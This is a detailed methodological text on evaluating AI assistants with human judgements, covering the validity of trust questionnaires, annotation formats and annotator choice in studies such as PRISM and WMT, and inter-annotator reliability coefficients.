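A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose the developer writes five items about the accuracy of the assistant's drafts and five about the warmth of its tone. Items on the same subject correlate 0.6, and items on different subjects don't correlate at all. Of the 45 possible pairs of items, 20 are on the same subject, so the average correlation is 20 × 0.6 / 45, or about 0.27. Alpha is then 2.67 / 3.4, or about 0.78. The developer could report this respectable alpha for a "trust" score that adds together two unrelated qualities. Users who find the assistant accurate but cold would get the same score as users with the opposite view.

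Alpha also rises as items are added, even if the items correlate no more strongly than before. This is why Boateng and colleagues put alpha after the test of structure.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, relied too heavily on alpha. They tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale on 540 people who read about AI systems performing well or badly, or acting with or without integrity. Like Scharowski and colleagues, they found two factors, trust and distrust. But they kept the single score, arguing that the scale's high alpha, 0.94, suggested that its items measured a similar construct. A high alpha does not show this, as the example of accuracy and warmth illustrates. A single score is easier to defend here, though, because trust and distrust are strongly related, while accuracy and warmth in the example are unrelated.

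McGrath and colleagues then made a three-item version, the S-TIAS, for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly without interrupting people for long. Respondents rate whether they are confident in the AI assistant, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. The scale's alpha is 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the three items, so they are nearly the same question in different words. In two further experiments with 362 people in total, scores on both the short and full scales were lower when the assistant performed badly or lacked integrity. The short scale also predicted people's stated intention to use the assistant about as well as the full scale did.

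The S-TIAS therefore looks suitable for tracking general confidence over a long session. It is less useful for finding out why confidence fell, because all three items come from the positive half of the original scale and none mentions integrity.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 Americans rate how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy search answers were, and called the combined score trust. They defended it with alphas above 0.87 and factor loadings above 0.4, but an item with a loading of 0.4 shares only 16 per cent of its variance with the factor. More basically, these statistics do not show whether the score measures trust in a search system or belief in one particular answer. The items are about the answer, so the score is probably better read as credibility.

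### Telling one factor from another

Average variance extracted, or AVE, is the mean of a factor's squared standardized loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.60, so the factor explains on average about 60 per cent of the variance in its items. The usual minimum is 0.5, below which more of the items' variance comes from other sources than from the factor.

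For the benevolence and integrity part of the Human-AI Trust Scale, Sun and colleagues report an average variance extracted (AVE) of 0.589. AVE is the mean of the squared loadings, which is 0.46 for the loadings in the same table. The published figures match a running average over all the items down to that row, so the stronger factors higher in the table raise the figures for the weaker ones. The same mistake seems to affect omega, a reliability coefficient similar to alpha. Sun and colleagues report 0.969 for this part, but its loadings give about 0.81. The items are still reasonably consistent with one another, but this part of the scale is much weaker than its published statistics suggest.

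AVE also helps to test whether two factors are distinct. A common rule is that a factor should share more variance with its own items than with any other factor. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, applied this rule in an experiment in which 403 Americans debated a chatbot labelled as American or Chinese. Before the debate, participants filled in an 11-item trust scale meant to cover competence, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so they shared 93 per cent of their variance, more than their AVEs of about 66 and 81 per cent. A two-factor model also fitted almost as well as a three-factor one (CFI 0.955 against 0.957), so the researchers merged benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust".

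These participants had only read a short description of the chatbot. They had never seen it be kind but dishonest, or honest but indifferent, so they may have had no basis for rating kindness and honesty separately. People who had used it for months might have distinguished the two.

The experiment also provides better evidence than any fit index that human-like trust and trust in competence are separate constructs. Participants reported less human-like trust in the chatbot when it had the Chinese label, but the same trust in its competence. If the two were one construct, the label should have affected both.

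A scale should also correlate with outside measures in the expected way. McGrath and colleagues found that trust in an AI system usually correlated with a general tendency to trust machines, but mostly not with a tendency to trust people. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people said they used generative AI. Both measures in each correlation come from questionnaires, so these results don't show whether people who report trusting a system actually rely on its answers.

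### Why trust scales disagree about the number of factors

The Trust in Automation Scale seems to have two factors, the Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale three, and the Human-AI Trust Scale four. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes two older scales that drew on the same theory of trust in automation, but one has three dimensions and the other has six. The six include familiarity and a general propensity to trust, which, under the theory, influence trust but are not part of it.

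Much of the disagreement comes from the item pools, because factor analysis can only group the items it is given. Sun and colleagues included statements such as "AI is my close friend" and found an affective factor. Lai and colleagues included three similarly worded items about explanations and found a transparency factor. The Trust in Automation Scale has neither kind of item, so it could not have produced either factor.

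Wording can also create factors. Distrust items are nearly always worded negatively and trust items positively, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. That tendency alone would make the negative items correlate with one another and look like a separate factor. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since trust and distrust related differently to positive and negative emotions.

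The Human-AI Trust Scale does not settle whether trust and perceived risk are separate constructs, because its perceived-risk factor consists entirely of negative items. Four of them come almost unchanged from the distrust half of the Trust in Automation Scale. Sun and colleagues cite the 3.7 per cent of users in their sample who scored high on both trust and risk as evidence that the two can coexist. Some of these users may have mixed feelings, but users who tend to agree with every item would get the same scores. Researchers could test this better by adding positive items about low risk, such as "The AI is honest with me", and checking whether they group with the other risk items or with the other positive ones.

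So the number of factors depends on the items, the respondents and the researchers' choices as well as on trust itself. Trust still has structure. Studies repeatedly find confidence in what a system can do as a factor, and several teams have found it separate from a sense that the system is caring or friendly. But "trust in AI" seems to be several related attitudes, and two validated scales can measure different ones. The developer of the paperwork assistant should choose the scale whose items match its own definition, and report the parts separately before adding them up. If the developer only wants to know whether users believe the assistant's drafts, a scale with items about friendship would be a poor choice, even if it fits the data well.

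### Comparing scores between groups

Sun and colleagues surveyed two countries, and many evaluators want to compare groups of users in this way. Such comparisons are fair only if the scale works the same way in each group, a property called measurement invariance. For one item, the model is

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the part of the average answer that does not depend on trust. Researchers test for invariance in three increasingly strict steps, and often accept a step if it lowers the comparative fit index (CFI) by no more than 0.01.

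If the same items group into the same factors in both countries (configural invariance), researchers can speak of the same parts of trust in each, but can't yet compare numbers. If the loadings are also equal (metric invariance), a given rise in trust changes the answer to each item by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether trust is more strongly associated with heavier use in one country than in the other. Comparing average trust also requires equal intercepts (scalar invariance), so that people with equal trust give the same answers on average in both countries.

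Suppose the developer surveys users in two countries who trust the assistant equally, at 3.0 on a five-point scale. In country B, the translator used a verb for "depend on" that also means "use often", so users there rate that item 0.8 points higher than users in country A.

| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers are accurate | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The assistant understands my request | 3.0 | 3.0 |
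| I would act on the assistant's advice | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| I depend on the assistant | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Respondents in Country B appear to trust the assistant more only because of one verb in one item. The structure and loadings could be identical in both countries, so only the test of intercepts would reveal the problem. The developer could then give that item its own intercept in each country, which is called partial invariance, and compare trust using the other three items as anchors.

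The test cannot detect a bias that shifts the answers to every item together. If every item sounded milder in country B, or if people there gave higher ratings to everything, the shift would appear in the model as a real difference in trust.

Sun and colleagues found equal structure and equal loadings across China and the United States, but only some equal intercepts. They still conclude that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". That conclusion is fair for gender but too strong for the two countries, whose raw average scores should not be compared. They also report that Americans were less likely than Chinese respondents to belong to the most trusting group of users. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the items, and part from the samples, since the American sample was about ten years older on average and included fewer women.

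### Items written for robots and office software

Most evaluators borrow a questionnaire instead of building one. Two of the most popular are older than today's chat systems, though researchers also use them to test how the framing of a chatbot affects its ratings. One is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for people who had met a robot. Respondents rate the robot's anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability and perceived intelligence by placing it between pairs of opposites, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". In a fifth part, on perceived safety, they rate their own feelings, for example from anxious to relaxed.

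Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues developed the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT, 2003) by surveying employees whose organizations were introducing new software. Its main scales cover whether the software improves people's work, whether it is easy to use, whether others expect them to use it, and whether they have the resources and support they need.

Some of these items transfer easily. A user can say whether the paperwork assistant seems intelligent or saves time. Others have no clear meaning for a chat system. One Godspeed item asks whether the robot moves rigidly or elegantly, but a text assistant does not move. A user who feels relaxed after a session may feel safe with the assistant, or may be relieved that the insurance claim is finished. One UTAUT item is about whether using the system improves the chances of a pay rise, which makes little sense for someone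 appealing against a parking fine. "Easy to use" is ambiguous because almost anyone can type a question into a chat window, but getting a correct answer and recognizing a wrong one are much harder. The item does not specify which of these tasks the user should rate.

Godspeed's anthropomorphism and animacy scales also share an item, the pair "artificial" and "lifelike". Their scores are therefore bound to be related to some extent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the two separately.

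Small changes of wording may not solve such problems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications on trust in AI, researchers modify the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check the altered version, even though the terms used for a technology affect how people judge it.

Items about trust between people can also change meaning when they are used to rate an AI. In the Human-AI Trust Scale, respondents rate whether they could confide in the AI and know that "he/she" would not tell others. A user rating a chatbot might be thinking about data leaks or the company reading the conversation, rather than the gossip they would worry about with a friend. Another item is about whether the AI would refrain from criticizing the respondent in front of other people, but few chatbots have any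 opportunity to criticize a user publicly. That item's loading of 0.58 is one of the lowest in the scale. An evaluator who borrows a questionnaire should at least repeat the trial interviews with users of the new system and rerun the confirmatory analysis on their answers.

### A scale built for one quality

Schuff and colleagues built a new scale for perceived system predictability, the feeling that one can tell how a system will behave, rather than adapting a general trust scale. They first asked 20 people to describe in their own words what it meant to understand an AI system, and another 20 to describe what it felt like to predict one. They used these answers and theories of uncertainty to distinguish three aspects of predictability: having seen enough of the system's behavior, the behavior being consistent, and feeling able to predict it overall.

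One scale began with 60 items, which were cut to 12 after six experts rated them and 25 people took part in two rounds of trial interviews. The 12 were cut to six after a survey of 200 people, who judged fictional systems that sorted colored shapes into two classes. The scale's alpha was 0.961, and scores differed between systems designed to be more predictable and those designed to be less predictable.

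This process did not settle how many factors the scale has. Models with one factor and with three both fitted well, but scores on the three factors correlated at about 0.9. The researchers recommend using one overall score and keeping the three separate scores for cases where theory suggests they will differ. They also ran the confirmatory analysis on the same 200 people whose answers they had used to choose the items, so the good fit partly results from that choice.

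In a second study, another 200 people saw 20 decisions by a program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted its decisions on new reviews. When the researchers added randomness to the program, people predicted it less accurately but felt it was just as predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and overestimated how well they understood the program. Participants may also have had little chance to notice the randomness, because only two of the reviews appeared more than once.

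The scale measures something more clearly defined than most trust scales do, but it may not be ready for chat systems. Both programs in the studies had only two possible outputs, whereas a chat assistant may word its reply differently every time and still give the same advice. A user who rates "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" could be thinking of the wording, the advice or the tone, and trial interviews would be the easiest way to find out which.

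## Choosing annotators, instructions and answer formats

Questionnaires cover what users think of the paperwork assistant. To label its two thousand answers for helpfulness, the developer has to hire annotators, instruct them and choose a format for their judgements. Annotators could score each answer, choose the better of two or list the mistakes. Each format produces different data, and the choice of annotators can affect the data even more.

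### Rating one answer or comparing two

A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but both may be unusable. A developer deciding whether an assistant is good enough to release therefore needs ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings partly because researchers can convert them into rankings but cannot convert rankings into ratings. Ratings also record how strongly someone prefers an answer. But rating takes more thought than comparing, which adds noise, and two people who like an answer equally may score it 70 and 85.

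Comparisons avoid some of these problems. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) points out that people find it hard to apply an absolute scale consistently, and cites research in which comparisons gave more reliable labels. But *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites a newer study by Dsouza and Kovatchev that found the two formats about equally reliable. Comparisons don't guarantee agreement, either. When de Langis and colleagues had three people compare each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

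The same person can give different answers when ranking and when rating. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. Participants' highest-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 68.8 per cent of the time. Across all four models, the average Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties about 79 per cent of pairs would have matched. Participants gave both judgements in the same sitting, so changes of mind probably don't explain most of the mismatch.

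The ratings did show one difference that the rankings did not. The researchers had trained two of the models on people's earlier preferences, one on everyone's pooled together and the other with an adjustment for each participant. The individually adjusted model scored 1.46 points higher on average, a small but statistically significant difference. The rankings showed no significant difference in how often people put each model first.

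Comparisons are suited to choosing between two versions of an assistant, and ratings to claims about how good the assistant is. With many versions, the developer also needs a statistical model to turn comparisons into a ranking. The developer should choose the format before seeing any results, because when versions are close, the choice of format could change which one wins.

### Sliders, steps and several answers at once

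A slider from 0 to 100 allows fine distinctions, but annotators have to decide for themselves what a 60 means. A few labelled categories are easier to apply consistently, though they can hide small differences. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise for judging translations, dividing the scale into steps of 5 points and describing each range. For example, 45 to 60 meant that the main ideas came across but the text needed substantial revision.

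With the new scale, clearer guidelines and a tutorial, the scores that two translators gave the same translation differed by an average of 13.4 points, down from 15.9. Annotators also marked more errors but took about 11 per cent longer. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so their experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

They also tested showing annotators several translations of the same text at once and having them score each from 0 to 100. Showing three at a time cut the average time per translated passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. This method lets annotators compare translations while still giving each an absolute score.

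Annotators saved time when they saw three translations together, but they marked only 1.5 errors per passage, compared with 1.9 when they saw one. They may have been less thorough, or they may have decided after comparing the translations that some oddities were acceptable. A translation also tended to score slightly lower beside a stronger one. The developer could limit this effect by shuffling which of the assistant's answers appear together.

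### Scoring the whole or marking the mistakes

Machine translation researchers have argued about these formats for longer than most. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, has run human evaluations since 2006 and has changed its method several times. It began with 5-point ratings, used rankings from 2008 to 2016, and then adopted scores from 0 to 100. These are the main methods that researchers have compared in recent years:

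| Method | What the annotator does | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | Gives each translation a score from 0 to 100 | The annotator |
| Scalar Quality Metric (SQM) | Chooses a level from 0 to 6, with descriptions of the main levels | The annotator |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error and gives it a type and severity | A formula |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks minor and major errors, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | The annotator |
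| Contrastive ESA | Does the same for several translations on one screen | The annotator |

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a version of MQM in which most minor errors add 1 point and most major errors add 5. A passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. This statistical reason doesn't show that a major error is five times as bad for the reader. If the paperwork assistant's developer copied the formula, five clumsy phrases would count as much as one wrong appeal deadline.

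When annotators mark errors, developers can see why an answer got its score. Among the machine systems in Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, eTranslation was the most fluent but only fourth for accuracy, while a system from Tohoku University and its partners was the most accurate. A single overall score would have hidden this. Scoring criteria separately is worth the extra work if the developer would act on the results, for instance by fixing factual errors before tone.

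But a list of errors leaves out a text's strengths. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, literary texts unexpectedly got the highest scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that annotators who look for errors may give high scores to translations that are technically correct but lose the author's voice. The scores may also have been high because the literary texts skipped the step that selected harder material. Similarly, a letter to a landlord could contain no mistakes and still fail to persuade. ESA lets annotators consider such qualities in the final score, although they give that score just after looking for errors.

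### Ties and "cannot tell"

Annotators who must choose between two answers will pick one even if they think both are equally good. A "tie" button lets them say so, but it also gives them an easy way to avoid hard decisions. Chang and colleagues kept the forced choice and also asked annotators whether they were guessing, leaning one way or certain. An evaluator can then give less weight to guesses, or check whether guesses are more common on certain kinds of question.

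Annotators should be able to answer "cannot tell" separately from calling a tie. One annotator may judge two insurance letters equally helpful, while another may not know whether the policy covers burst pipes. If both have to press the same button or choose the middle of the scale, the developer won't know whether the letters are equally helpful or the comparison needs a better-qualified annotator. In PRISM, participants could mark a quality as not applicable instead of rating it, so questions about safety, for example, didn't produce middling scores when they were irrelevant.

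### Crowd workers and experts

Freitag and colleagues showed how much the choice of annotators can matter. They took ten sets of translations, including some by humans, for each of two language pairs from WMT's 2020 evaluation. Professional translators marked errors with the whole document in view. Other professionals and crowd workers separately rated the translations from 0 to 6.

The professionals who used the simple 0-to-6 scale ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the error marking did. Both methods placed every set of human translations above every set of machine translations, but crowd workers using the 0-to-6 scale did not. For English–German, the crowd workers gave all ten sets average scores between 4.85 and 5.31, whereas the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals ranked a deliberately free human paraphrase third, the crowd workers ranked it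 fifth, and WMT's official ranking put it last. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

The annotators' expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the format for ranking whole systems. The format still made a difference for single passages, since scores from the two professional methods correlated at only about 0.5. The comparison with WMT's official results is harder to interpret, because WMT's crowd workers for Chinese–English judged translations against a human reference translation instead of the Chinese original. Their ranking correlated negatively with the one from error marking, which could be due to the reference, the workers or both.

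The context annotators see can matter too. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) raises the concern that people who see isolated sentences will miss errors that are apparent only from the surrounding text. Similarly, even an expert who sees only an assistant's last message can't tell that it contradicts the assistant's earlier advice.

WMT had moved away from anonymous crowds for most languages by 2025. It used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The annotators included professional translators, linguists, students and "expert crowd" workers who had performed well on a commercial platform. To check them, WMT gave all annotators for a language pair the same control task, and the average correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic.

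Neither figure is easy to interpret. Several systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic and scored close to zero, so annotators may have agreed mainly because some outputs were obviously wrong. For Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the translations are largely unusable, but with agreement as low as 0.17, the low scores may be partly due to the annotators.

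WMT (2026) planned a contrastive human evaluation for this year, with contrastive ESA as the source of error annotations. It also planned to have people judge nearly every submitted system, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones they would judge. The 2025 results help explain why. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges usually placed it lower. Its developers had trained it with automatic metrics similar to those in the ranking.

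### People with a stake in the answer

Professional knowledge does not qualify an annotator to judge everything. For example, a disabled claimant may be better able than an insurance lawyer to judge whether a letter describes her condition in a way she could accept.

Leaving a group out can harm its members in ways that an average does not show. Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to simulate letting 100 Americans choose one AI model for everyone. Average satisfaction across the population appeared to be at least as high when all 100 were white as when they were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have seen no reason to recruit non-white people.

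The people who held the conversations can judge whether an answer met their needs, but they may miss a factual error, such as a wrong deadline. The developer could have experts check the facts, then keep the experts' results separate from the users' judgments.

### PRISM as a model of linked collection

PRISM is a good example of how to collect people's judgements of their own conversations. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. They included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller country-specific studies to balance recruitment across the rest of the world.

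Participants first filled in a survey in which they described their background and values, and wrote in their own words how an AI model should behave. They also used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Most people agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether an AI should reflect their values, and the average rating for this was 54.

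Participants then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. Participants continued with the model they had rated highest, and rated two of its replies at each further turn. Afterwards they rated how well that model had done on the same qualities as in the survey, rated how important each quality had been in their choice, and wrote comments on the whole conversation. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations.

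A pseudonymous identifier links everything one person contributed, so researchers can compare what someone said they wanted with the reasons they later gave for a choice. Most preference datasets do not allow this. The two were only weakly correlated. People may not know what they will value until they see an answer, but the topic and the task design could also explain the gap. By contrast, people's ratings of a model on a particular quality were strongly correlated with how important they said that quality had been in their choice. They may have been justifying the choice after making it.

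*PRISM-X* also used the link to invite the same people back two years later. When shown their original description of how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because people tend to agree with their own words, and nearly half edited the description when given the chance.

PRISM's main limitation is that participants chose their own topics, so few judged the same answers. One model's higher score may therefore partly reflect the questions it got. All participants spoke English and worked on a crowdsourcing platform, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings, which makes the data less informative about an assistant that drafts whole letters. All 21 models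 date from 2023 or earlier. The developer of the paperwork assistant would do better to copy PRISM's design than to reuse its scores.

### Guidelines, training and pilots

PRISM gave participants no definition of a good answer because the researchers wanted personal opinions. For a task with firmer standards, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear instructions, practice rounds with feedback, and short sessions to limit fatigue. WMT limited each MQM task to documents of at most 12 sentences for the same reason.

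A small pilot should come before the main collection. Kraus and Kroll advise checking whether each disagreement came from a flaw in the task, an ambiguity in the guidelines or a real difference of opinion. The developer can fix the first two. But if annotators have different opinions about whether an apology belongs in a complaint to a landlord, a stricter rule would produce agreement without settling what users want.

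Kraus and Kroll warn against over-defining a concept. They retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll prefer to rely on concepts that people recognize but can't easily define.

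This is compatible with the advice to define a construct before measuring it, as long as the developer separates its own definition from what it tells annotators. The developer needs to know precisely whether it is studying factual accuracy or users' sense of being helped. Annotators who check accuracy need detailed rules, but people who report whether they felt helped need a clear question, and rules about what counts as help would get in the way.

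### How annotators read before they choose

Telling annotators to read everything doesn't ensure that they do. De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers with all the text blurred. Participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, so the software could record what they read, in what order and for how long.

People often made up their minds before they finished reading. They skipped more words as an answer went on, especially in the answer they rejected. In 54 per cent of cases they returned to a part they had already read, most often in the answer they went on to choose. The researchers suggest that people were confirming their choice, and spent less effort checking that the other answer was worse.

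Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. These are only correlations, and difficult pairs could cause both the switching and the disagreement. Annotators also had to read by moving a mouse over blurred text, which is slower and less natural than ordinary reading. Still, those who agreed didn't read a larger share of the text than those who disagreed, so high agreement doesn't show that anyone read to the end.

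That is a problem for the paperwork assistant, because the deadline may well be in the last paragraph of its letters. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. If the developer plants errors to test its labels, it should put some of them near the end.

Attention checks also have limits. In 2025, WMT dropped its usual quality-control items because they were expensive and unreliable. It replaced them with the shared control task, which can identify unusually strict annotators as well as careless ones. WMT also had two annotators score each passage in its ESA evaluations.

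### When a chatbot supplies the answer

Attention checks were designed to catch careless people, and an annotator who pastes the task into a chatbot may pass them easily. A language model can follow an instruction such as "choose the second option to show that you are reading". The PRISM study discouraged participants from submitting AI-written responses, but such a request depends on their honesty.

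*PRISM-X* gives some idea of how such answers would affect the data. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the part of each participant, using that person's background, values and stated preferences. It picked the participant's favorite of the four models 40.1 per cent of the time when it read the participant's conversations, and 32.3 per cent of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8 per cent of the time.

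Yet the estimated strengths of the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with those from the human rankings, and the simulation that held its own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did. An evaluator who checked only the final ranking could therefore fail to notice that a chatbot had written many of the answers, while losing most of the information about individual users. Chatbot answers in a real case might be less faithful than the simulated ones, since a dishonest annotator would probably not give the chatbot a detailed profile of herself.

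The simulated users varied less than people did and were much more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. The effect of position was detectable because Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the answers. A developer that also shuffles answers can look for simulated users by checking for annotators who keep choosing one position, though some careless people will do this too.

Records of how annotators worked may also help. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging annotations that follow abnormally fast reading, which could catch someone who copies the text elsewhere without reading it. This would work less well against an AI agent that controls the mouse and imitates a reader's pauses. For a high-stakes evaluation, the developer could have some annotators work under supervision and compare their labels with those it collects online.

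## Estimating how reliable the ratings are

After collecting labels, the developer needs to know how many of the differences between them would recur with other annotators, or with the same annotators on another day. The developer can estimate this from answers that several people labelled independently. Evaluators use several coefficients to summarize these labels, and the same labels can score very well on one and poorly on another.

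### What each coefficient counts as error

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two annotators gave the same label. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each one as often as they actually did. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable AI behavior, pairs of people judged whether each of 90 responses contained a particular violation. They agreed 88.9 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, which implies an expected chance agreement of about 54 per cent.

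When one category is rare, per cent agreement can be high while kappa is low. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 of the paperwork assistant's answers for wrong deadlines. Each flags 40, but they flag only 10 of the same answers. They agree on those 10 and on the 930 that neither flagged, so agreement is 94 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3 per cent, so kappa is only 0.22. If each had flagged half of the answers, 94 per cent agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is the more useful figure here because each annotator confirms only a quarter of the other's flags. But it depends on very few answers. If 15 flags had matched instead of 10, kappa would have been 0.35, so the developer should publish the counts too.

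Krippendorff's alpha (a different statistic from the Cronbach's alpha of questionnaires) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories, all disagreements count equally. For ratings, evaluators often square the difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

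The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in ratings that comes from the things rated. Its absolute-agreement version counts differences in annotators' general strictness as error, while its consistency version ignores them. If one annotator rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter one rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is lower.

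| Coefficient | What counts as error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any difference | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Any difference, after allowing for chance | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | Any difference, with large gaps counting more | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Strictness, and differences in how annotators order or space the answers | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Only differences in how annotators order or space the answers | 1.00 |

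If the developer only wants to rank these answers, the colleague's strictness doesn't matter and the last figure is the relevant one. The developer needs absolute agreement if it wants to advertise an average label of 4.

How often ratings fall within one point of each other can also be a misleading measure of reliability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5. Two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other 81.5 per cent of the time for similarity of meaning and 78.1 per cent for overall similarity. But Krippendorff's alpha was lower for meaning (0.33) than for overall similarity (0.37). Ratings that bunch together will often be within a point of each other even if annotators barely distinguish one pair from another.

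Published reliability values vary so much that no single figure is typical. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 annotation studies and found that Krippendorff's alpha among human annotators averaged 0.61 in half of them and 0.28 in the other half. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an ICC of 0.996. That is the reliability of their average rating, written ICC(2,k), rather than of one person's rating, written ICC(2,1). If evaluators omit the notation, readers may mistake the first for the second and overestimate how consistent individual annotators are.

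### The same responses in text and speech

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) found a large gap between those two kinds of ICC in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with two AI responses, and used a speech program to make an audio version of every response. For a quarter of the prompts, they chose pairs of responses with very different lengths.

The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States, assigned half to read and half to listen, and excluded 12 who failed an attention check. Participants rated both responses to each of 20 prompts on a 1-to-100 slider like PRISM's, then chose the better response or called a tie. Each response got about nine ratings from readers and about nine from listeners.

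| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ICC, average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for slider ratings | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for choices, ordered | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha for choices, unordered | 0.03 | 0.01 |

None of the differences between text and audio in this table is statistically significant. The figures in the last row are near zero probably because Broukhim and colleagues computed them from the raw labels "A" and "B". These labels depended on which response came first, so two people who preferred the same response could have opposite labels.

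Readers and listeners used the slider differently. When readers named a winner, their two ratings were 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. A rule that treats any gap below 30 points as a tie would therefore discard many of the listeners' real preferences.

The researchers also averaged the ratings for each response. By these averages, readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement seems real. When a prompt asked for "an interesting fact" about fish, one response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, by 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. In a statistical model, the effect of listening also differed from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain.

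Much of the disagreement between readers and listeners could be noise. Using 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split each group into two random halves. The halves agreed on the winner only 54 per cent of the time for readers and 56 per cent for listeners. Two full-sized groups would probably agree more often, since each half had only four or five raters per response and these 30 prompts produced less reliable ratings than the full 100. Still, the 53 per cent figure alone does not show that people want different things from text and speech.

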